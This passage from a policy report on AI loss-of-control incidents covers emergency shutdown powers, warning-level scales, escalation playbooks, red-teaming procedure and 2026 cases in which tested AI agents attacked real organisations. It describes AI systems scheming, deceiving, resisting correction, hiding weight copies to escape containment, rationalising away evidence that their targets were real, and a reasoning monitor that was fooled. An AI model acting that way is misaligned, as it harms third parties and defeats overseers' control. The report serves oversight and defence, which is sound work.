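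Other proposals are less specific. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, California published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown, and three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers over dangerous models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the summaries of the California recommendations and the SAFE AI Act do not specify what evidence would justify an order. None of the bills has become law.

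### Why cutting the power may not work

If the developer cannot stop the agent, the next step is to ask the data centre's operator to stop it, but the operator may refuse or be unreachable. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to compel an unwilling operator is a court order, which takes time. Cutting the building off from the internet requires reaching many private network companies, and the agent can continue if even one connection is missed.

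Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut power to a data centre, though this looks like the simplest response. The best-known federal emergency power over the grid, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, serves the opposite purpose. It lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and lines, as *The President and the Power Grid* explains. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A power cut will achieve little if the agent can copy itself elsewhere before officials can find it and issue an order.

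Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to maintain a working shutdown mechanism. The Act would not help in Colgan and colleagues' scenario if the firm running the agent earned less than $500 million a year from it.

### The missing threshold

A government with adequate powers would still need to know when to use them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk.

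Somani and colleagues trace part of the problem to detection. Governments and developers have not agreed which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test. Anyone can modify an open model and run it unobserved. By the time somebody notices, the system may have gained so many resources that containment fails. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

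Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a possible starting point borrowed from intelligence agencies. They list seven warning indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
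- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or help beyond its limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation.
- **Drift:** gradually losing its intended behaviour during use.

The evidence for these indicators then sets a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
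|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

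The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But it harmed an outside company and showed at least three indicators: unauthorised resource acquisition, coordination to get around human control, and deception. That looks more like level 4. A government using the scale should classify an incident by where its effects occur rather than where the agent started.

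Each level also needs a set response. A government could decide, for example, that at level 3 developers and agencies meet within a day, and that at level 4 a named official can order temporary restrictions. Without such a rule, officials could agree that an incident was at level 4 and still disagree about what to do.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches the response to the type of failure as well as its severity. It addresses only catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so the only defense is to make infrastructure harder to take over beforehand.

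Accidental loss of control comes from how systems interact. Thousands of trading agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a market before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another stops the process, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that people install in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect.

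In adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against attempts to contain it. If its operators cut one connection, it may find another. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating through increasingly severe steps, each authorised by more senior people, and keeping every step in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
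|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, up to one data centre | Automatic stops, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

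Containing an adversarial AI system does not eliminate it. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides copies of its weights on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax their restrictions. Responders would have to find those copies before restoring the network.

The scheme is least convincing for class 2 accidents. Gruetzemacher lists international shutdowns as circuit breakers but also writes that automatic measures are generally unsuitable at this level, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster. The second view is more persuasive, because patients may die if a shutdown cuts power to a hospital, whereas a stock exchange can reopen after an unnecessary halt.

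He also acknowledges that he has not explained how responders would tell accidental from adversarial cases. This may be very hard during an incident, since many interacting agents can look like one determined opponent. The Hugging Face agents looked like one, and outside investigators needed days with the records to work out a likely motive. Similar behaviour could come from a hidden human attacker or from an accident in which some agents begin to resist correction.

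OpenAI first responded to the July agents with a quick reset and restart, much like a circuit breaker, which did not contain them for long. Treating every runaway loop as hostile, however, would keep useful services offline for days. Responders can delay part of the choice between these approaches by starting with a fast, reversible stop that suits both cases. They need to identify the type of failure before restarting, and they should not allow an automatic reset until someone has checked whether the system tried to get around the stop.

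### A national security case before release

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers largely define in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a national security case, a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose unacceptable risks such as a large cyberattack or loss of control. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, even if nobody had been harmed.

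Ortega illustrates the proposal with an attack on an electricity grid:

1. **Before release,** the developer acknowledges that its model could help with a cyberattack but claims that the safeguards resist jailbreaks.
2. **Discovery.** The developer finds that someone has used the model to prepare targeted phishing messages to grid employees, presumably to bring the grid down. This weakens the claim about safeguards, so it is an incident.
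3. **Six hours later,** the developer calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, what it has blocked and what it knows about the attacker.
4. **Containment.** The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not gone ahead, helps to protect employees and passes the attacker's details to the police.
5. **After 20 days,** the agency investigates. With the attacker's full logs and access to the model, it finds a new jailbreak that got past the filter.
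6. **Repair.** The agency orders this developer, and others that had overlooked phishing, to add it to their cases. Developers must also test new models against similar jailbreaks before release.

The example shows the value of broad claims. The developer had not considered phishing, but the event still contradicted its general claim about safeguards. A developer could try to report less by claiming as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. He does not settle how much an event must weaken a claim before the developer has to report it. If any successful jailbreak counted, the agency could receive far more reports than it could read.

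In June, the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. A national security case might have narrowed the dispute by specifying in advance which abilities the safeguards had to block, and whether it mattered if other models offered the same abilities. Both sides could then have tested the jailbreak against that standard.

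Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered either of the 2026 incidents, which came from OpenAI's internal agents. He notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, and the incidents are a good reason to require this. The proposal sets a threshold for reporting but not for a shutdown, and says only that the agency would coordinate containment "if appropriate".

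### The four phases in China

Zhang and colleagues link preparation to response through the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. The phases already exist in law, and TC260 has adopted them for AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each should contain:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit to safeguards at each one. They also set up direct channels to the authorities.
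- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests. Companies that rent out computing power look for signs that an AI is copying itself.
- **Response and rescue:** developers restrict or suspend dangerous models, and computing companies cut off the hardware an escaped system needs.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for failures without assigning blame, developers update their safeguards, and everyone rehearses past incidents and near misses.

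Lessons from the last phase then inform the first. Including computing companies is the most useful feature for a case like the one that opened this section, because the data centre could stop an agent that the developer could not. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, comparing their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so they say less about who would order a shutdown over a company's objection.

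They want the thresholds to be mandatory, because companies can change voluntary ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A binding rule would reduce that difficulty within China, though Chinese companies would still face competitors abroad.

### Agreements drafted in advance

An AI agent in one country can attack hospitals in another while its copies run in a third. Gruetzemacher warns that no country could manage such an incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. The policy institute Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis so that they do not have to negotiate them from scratch during one.

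Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments had the political will to adopt it. Chatham House wants AI agreements to have fixed core obligations, optional parts that governments can match to the crisis, and enforcement by existing bodies. It also recommends "red lines" that activate agreed procedures, private channels between leaders, and rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes.

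The Kigali Amendment shows that an early draft can speed up a treaty, but its negotiators had years to amend an agreement that already worked. Governments may have only hours to respond to an escaped agent. The most useful preparations are therefore ones that need no new consent during the incident, such as a standard request to suspend a machine in another country, with a contact who can approve it at night. International organisations can also adapt existing arrangements. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

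### Acting early or waiting for proof

Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each class of measure at about the damage the measure itself would do. This is a sensible way to keep the response proportionate, but officials should count the harm they can still prevent, not the harm already done. Otherwise they would wait to act until the incident had done as much damage as the measure would.

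Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *L* if the emergency is real. The shutdown is worthwhile on average if the probability of a real emergency exceeds *C*/*L*. The table applies this to two invented cases in which officials put that probability at 30%. They can act now or wait until they are certain, by which time a fifth of the preventable harm will have happened.

| | Close one data centre | Cut a national network |
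|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Harm prevented by acting now | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Minimum probability | 1% | 20% |
| Average net benefit of acting now | $580 million | $5 billion |
| Average net benefit of waiting | $474 million | $9 billion |

Closing the data centre immediately is better, because an unnecessary closure would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. Waiting is better for the national network, although acting now would also be worthwhile on average. If waiting let half the preventable harm happen instead of a fifth, the benefit of waiting would fall to $4.5 billion and acting now would be slightly better. The decision therefore depends heavily on how fast the incident is spreading, which officials may not know.

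Real estimates would be much less certain. Money is a poor measure of deaths, nobody has good figures for a catastrophic loss of control, and an agent that falsifies logs can make the probability look low. But governments have made such decisions quickly before. Ortega notes that US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation.

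Preparation can also make emergency action less disruptive. Gruetzemacher recommends protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power, partly so that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown when necessary. Businesses can benefit from preparation too. An executive at the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that losing a model could disrupt work overnight. If a shutdown is ordered on a false alarm, it does less harm to a hospital that has practised working without its AI system.

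### Misuse and false alarms

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to misuse a kill-switch law more often than they use it to stop an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he adds that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. The article also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. That criticism is weak because the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

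Senator Rand Paul raised a different worry when he blocked a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A narrow definition of covered systems would address his concern, and the Kill Switch Act's thresholds for cost and revenue would exclude most such software. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the switch. This reduces the risk of government misuse, but a company deceived by its own AI agent would not know to use the switch.

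The June order is the strongest evidence for the objectors. Officials acted on disputed evidence, under a law meant for exports, and cut off users around the world for weeks. But the order also shows that a government without a dedicated emergency law may still act, using a blunter power with fewer safeguards. Refusing to pass such a law therefore does not remove the risk of misuse.

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* makes a similar point about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster as almost any "man-made" threat to life or property and let the governor suspend regulations or take over private property in response. During COVID-19, several states restricted such powers only after governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute wants objective triggers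 and limits on scope and duration in place before an AI emergency. Chatham House also asks for predefined triggers, along with judicial limits and transparency.

The Kill Switch Act meets only some of these conditions. It requires a proportionate order, a report to Congress and access to a court. But a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the order has no end date. A better rule would let officials act at once but make the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge reviewed the evidence and renewed it. In June, that rule would have required the Commerce Department to defend its view of the jailbreak to a judge by Monday evening, while Anthropic's models were still offline.

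## Organising technical red-teaming across government and industry

Officials can examine a model's safeguards before a dispute like the one over the June jailbreak arises. Government testers and AI companies have run joint tests since 2024. These tests have led to repairs, but some in 2026 caused incidents when the AI agents being tested attacked real organisations.

### From a claim to a retest

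The procedure is much the same whoever does the testing:

1. Choose a claim that a test could disprove. "Our agent is secure" is too vague. "No email can make the inbox agent send customer records outside the company without approval" gives the retailer's testers something to attack.
2. Agree access and limits in writing, including the version under test, the safeguards left on, the systems that are off limits and the end date.
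3. Isolate the test from real customers and from strangers.
4. Name someone who watches the test and can stop it without asking anyone.
5. Record every attempt, including the failures, with the model version and settings.
6. Fix what the testers found, starting with the most harmful weakness.
7. Retest with the original attack, with variations on it and with ordinary tasks.
8. Disclose the result. The system's owner hears first, then anyone the weakness exposes. The public hears once a fix is in place, without details that would help an attacker.

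The claim also determines who should do the testing. OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from asking subject experts to judge what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two tests that followed most of these steps. In July 2025 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The centre's team had early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought that no attacker could use them. Further work showed that combining them with a weakness in the AI agent itself produced an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team might have closed the case too early without AI expertise, or never found the flaws without security expertise.

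The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. The two organisations met about once a week as the institute tested the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute tested them again. The institute produced more than a dozen reports, which led to changes in the product, how OpenAI enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which saved time but made the testers' job easier than a real attacker's would have been.

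### Company team, contractor, government institute or open competition

| | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Cost | What it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | Fullest, all year round | Lowest, since the testers work for the people who want to launch | Easy to keep | Salaries | Faults that return after an update |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the client pays | Set by contract | A fee, and time to agree the setup | Failures that need specialist tools |
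| Government institute | Can be deep, but usually voluntary | High, though the company can withdraw | Can use classified information | Public money, and the company's engineering time | Threats to national security |
| Open competition | Only what the organisers expose | Many outsiders, though developers may sponsor it | Low, apart from model names and attack details | Prizes, judging and computing | Many different attacks, and weaknesses that models share |

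A company should start with its own team, because there is little point in paying outsiders to find faults that staff could have found in a week. Outside testing is most useful for checking claims that the company has a commercial reason to believe.

The terms of an outside test can matter as much as the type of tester. In October 2026 METR, the evaluator that also studied the Hugging Face intrusion, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. It made no redactions. That same month, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

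In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have the arrangement than not. His objection is a good reason for METR to list what its team did not examine.

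Government institutes can pool their work. The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and AISI lists joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release later that year. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The assessment measured capability and did not red-team safeguards, so it helps responders judge what kind of attack to expect but not whether a company's defences would hold.

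### What the competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held a challenge for AI agents in 2025 with UK AISI as main sponsor and judging partner. Participants competed for cash on an online platform, and their results fed public leaderboards and benchmarks, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The organisers hid the models' names during the contest. A second competition, with CAISSI also involved, appears in Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

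| | 2025 agent challenge | Follow-up on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Targets | 44 harmful behaviours | 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The two success rates do not show whether agents became safer, because the models, tasks and participants differed. Gray Swan reports that the first contest paid out $171,800, which works out to less than $3 per successful attack, excluding judging and computing costs. Few companies could buy that variety of attacks from a contractor at that price.

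CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models in the follow-up at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If a company uses several models and someone breaks the most robust one, it should therefore check the others the same day.

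The contest is now a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on finished agent products, sponsored by the model's developer, Reflection, and other AI companies. Edelman and several co-authors work for developers or for the two government institutes, so the contests are less independent than the number of outside attackers suggests. But the organisers give the full data to both institutes, which can check the developers' conclusions.

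### Tests that reached real systems

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models' hacking abilities for leading AI developers before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attacked real organisations from environments that Irregular ran. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises or similar tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information, but the simulated network was connected to the real internet.

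| Company | Its account of the connection | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, and its prompt told the model it was offline | Four models broke into real systems, in seven runs |
| OpenAI | Irregular meant to isolate the test, and the instructions said there was no internet access | Exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target |
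| Google | A bug in the test environment opened the connection | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped |
| Meta | Its model did not escape a sandbox | Attacked a real company |
| Irregular | It made internet access available unintentionally | Not applicable |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore believed the environment was closed, and according to Anthropic, Irregular did too. None of their statements describes anyone checking the connection before the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepts that careful validation beforehand could have prevented it. In November, Irregular's chief executive said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

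Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes controlled internet access as essential for some realistic tests, so an open connection may not have looked wrong to the company's staff. Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers, which suggests that the earlier records allowed each side to assume different things.

The companies also disagree about how many scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to one, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents arose in a different scenario. A single faulty setting could have affected several scenarios, but customers need to know which ones. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but not how many it ran. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that, partly for this reason, a computer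 scientist at the University of Surrey called Irregular's report heavy on "marketing spin". The criticism is fair, because readers can't calculate the number of victims from the rate alone.

The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and stopped its own hacking tests the same day. It formally notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). If Irregular did not know before the 27th, other customers' tests could have kept running through the open connection for four days after Anthropic stopped its own.

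The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four incidents to a failure in the supply chain for tests rather than to four separate failures by models. A closed network would have prevented all four, but Anthropic has since revised its account of why the models attacked real targets. In July it thought they had believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, having found that the models explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. So although the environment failed first, the model was a poor second line of defence.

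Testers sometimes give models internet access on purpose, so a sealed network cannot be the only safeguard. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models with internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

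Nobody at UK AISI had been watching the runs live, and the agents' instructions did not limit their internet use. The institute's mistake in some prompts also made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening network controls and adding live monitoring, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

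### Checks for the sandbox and the contract

The table sets out the main remedies that the parties and one commentator have proposed, with the difference each might have made.

| Check | Proposed by | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed | Anthropic | Exposed the open connection before any attack |
| Confirm that the task has a solution within its limits | Anthropic and UK AISI | Removed one reason for agents to look elsewhere |
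| Compare fictional names with real web addresses before each run | Irregular | Caught the company whose name matched the target |
| Monitor each run live, with the power to end it | Anthropic and UK AISI | Stopped an attack while it was under way |
| Keep a dated record of each run's network rules, targets and safeguards | SC Media | Shown each customer whether the fault affected it |
| Notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment | SC Media | Replaced a chance discovery with a duty to tell |

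Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that testers should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas the model may use the false statement to dismiss evidence that a target is real. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices.

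Live monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is supposed to contain suspicious activity. Irregular notes that most existing tools flag the permitted attacks too. A monitor can avoid part of this problem by checking where traffic goes, since contact with an outside address should not happen in a sealed test, even if it looks harmless.

The contractual checks come from SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the same incidents. It also recommends giving customers the right to ask which of their past runs used a faulty setup. Ordinary contracts cover a breach of the customer's own data, so they might not require an evaluator to report a fault found during another customer's test. The contract should also name the person at each company who confirms the network setting, because in 2026 both sides could assume that the other had done it. It should specify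 in advance who makes the call if a test reaches an outside party.

Cutting every test off from the internet would make some tests less realistic, as Irregular argues, because real attackers use it. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. That is a reasonable compromise, provided that the access is monitored live.

### Requiring tests in procurement

A public agency that buys an AI agent can write the whole procedure into the tender and contract. The tender states the claims the product must meet, for example that a benefits assistant never changes a payment without an official's approval. The contract gives the agency's chosen tester access to the configured product, sets deadlines for repairs and makes acceptance depend on the retest. It should also require another test after any major change to the model, its tools or its permissions.

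Competition results help agencies draw up a shortlist because they show large differences between models. They are a poor substitute for testing the product itself, since the supplier will have connected the model to the agency's own records and accounts. A small agency that can't afford a separate test could share one with other buyers of the same product, then check only the settings that differ.

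The agency could also ask bidders to include a containment plan. Brennen recommends that every AI system have one before deployment, describing what to do with the system during the weeks it may take to find the cause of a failure. The red team can then try to show that the plan would not work.

It is unclear how many agencies already require any of this. The business magazine Raconteur argues that public bodies and regulated firms can no longer leave security to trusted suppliers and must test AI themselves. It notes that Britain's National Health Service and Financial Conduct Authority have published guidance on using AI, but such guidance does not necessarily bind suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's large AI suppliers concerns reports of security incidents, so the Pentagon would learn of failures after they happened. The government institutes test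 models but don't decide what other agencies buy. An agency that wants a tested product should put the requirement in its own contract.

### What responders do with the results

A red-team report should go to the incident response team as well as the engineers who built the system, because it shows which events should trigger the response plan. After its incidents, Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught them. Those that block actions in real time would have done so reliably. A newer type that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. A response team that knew this would use the outside connection as its trigger, whatever the model had written about it. METR reported in October 2026 that its researchers and others from Redwood Research had also red-teamed the monitoring that OpenAI uses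 on its internal agents.

Results can also fill gaps in playbooks. In UK AISI's test, one agent left accounts and files on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A playbook for an escaped agent should therefore include a search for anything the agent left on other people's services and a request to have it removed, as UK AISI did with GitHub.

Exercise planners can base scenarios on the findings, which staff cannot dismiss as far-fetched. A laboratory could rehearse the call that several developers received in July, in which a contractor reports that the developer's model has broken into a third party's systems and nobody yet knows how many runs are affected.

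### What a clean result is worth

Critics of red-teaming usually point out that it can prove that a weakness exists but never that none remains. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, by the same rule that applies to clean replays. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so this calculation probably understates the risk.

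Repeated tests can still show whether a defence is improving. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and set off many alarms while developing it. An attacker would therefore need more skill and be more likely to lose the account before succeeding, though this does not prove the safeguards secure. Repeating the same scenario also lets testers compare models. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a capture-the-flag test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% rate would still be a strong reason not to run the newer models in an unsealed test.

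Such comparisons are weaker if the model recognises the test. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Anthropic also warns that its reconstruction was a simulation, and that the newer models caused harm only after saying so.

A finding of no problems means little unless the testers say what they covered. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs that the company believed could have had internet access. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it still depends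 on Claude's ability to recognise a problem.

A useful coverage statement gives the model version, the safeguards that were on, the scenarios, the number of attempts, the testers' hours and anything they could not examine. It should also state who could veto publication, as METR's review does. When any of those conditions changes, the owner should treat the result as out of date until someone repeats the test.

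## Designing and scoring a tabletop exercise or live drill

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency's advice included exercising response plans regularly and designating people authorised to contain an attack. An exercise can check whether those people answer the phone at night and know what they may switch off.

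### From one decision to a second test

The same steps work for five people in a meeting room and, with many more planners, for a national exercise:

1. Pick one decision or handoff to test, such as whether the duty manager can get a supplier to pause an agent at night. Loth (2026), in *Practical tips for success*, recommends one measurable goal, for example containment within 30 minutes.
2. Invite the people who would make that decision, along with their deputies. CoSN (2025), an association for school technology leaders, would also include lawyers, press officers, business managers and, where relevant, outside suppliers.
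3. Write a scenario about systems the organisation really uses. Google re-creates its own past failures in a role-play it calls Wheel of Misfortune, according to O’Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. CISA publishes ready-made packages that planners can adapt.
4. Write the injects. Each needs a time, a recipient and a decision that it should force.
5. Set the success criteria before anyone plays. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an executive at AttackIQ warns that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment.
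6. Run it, with an observer who takes no part and writes down the time of each decision.
7. Review it the same day, while people still remember why they hesitated.
8. Give each fix to a named person with a deadline, then test the same handoff again.

An exercise depends heavily on the facilitator's follow-up questions. In *Test your scenario* (2026), Australia's National AI Centre advises that when a participant says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The centre also advises withholding the scenario from participants until the day, and opening the session by explaining that its purpose is to find gaps in processes, not to blame individuals.

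Times recorded with everyone in one room are usually too short, because a participant can reach the supplier by speaking to the person in the next chair. Putting the organisations in separate rooms and having them communicate by telephone gives more realistic times. Planners should mark every message as part of an exercise and keep it out of live mailboxes, since a real AI agent that reads a fictional complaint might act on it.

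### What an AI scenario needs

An AI scenario should make participants decide whether there is anything to respond to. In a ransomware scenario, locked files and a demand for payment usually make the attack obvious, so participants can start responding at once.

| | Ransomware scenario | AI scenario | How to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything wrong? | The ransom note settles it | A few complaints might be normal | Mix warning signs with routine complaints and a healthy-looking dashboard |
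| Who did it? | A criminal group | Possibly nobody | Decide the cause in advance, but make participants act before they learn it |
| Who holds the evidence? | Largely the victim | Often the supplier | Make participants ask for the logs, and have the supplier hesitate |
| What does stopping cost? | Often little, because systems are already down | A useful service stops | State how many people each hour of shutdown would affect |

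When the supplier holds the agent's records, participants should have to find out how much they can establish from their own logs while they wait for those records.

Doubt about whether there is an emergency is hard to simulate because participants expect one. Planners can occasionally write a scenario in which the agent is working properly and score an unnecessary shutdown as a mistake. Otherwise, staff may learn that switching everything off is always the right answer.

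In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play, *When AI goes HAIWIRE*, creates this doubt without an attacker. In Brennen's scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that people are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The detector could be biased and still be right about this video. Participants would have to decide whether anyone should rely on its result, and whom to warn, well before an investigation could explain the bias. Brennen also wants incident policies to specify when to keep monitoring a faulty system and when to intervene, which would make a good exercise objective.

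The National AI Centre's sessions also last an hour: ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects and ten to agree on actions. They need only three to five people, including the facilitator, and no technical knowledge. One scenario concerns a chatbot that misleads customers. In its guide, the centre tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works. This keeps a board meeting on track but would be a mistake in an exercise about containment, where somebody has to know whether the supplier can restore last week's version of the model.

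### How Cyber Storm works

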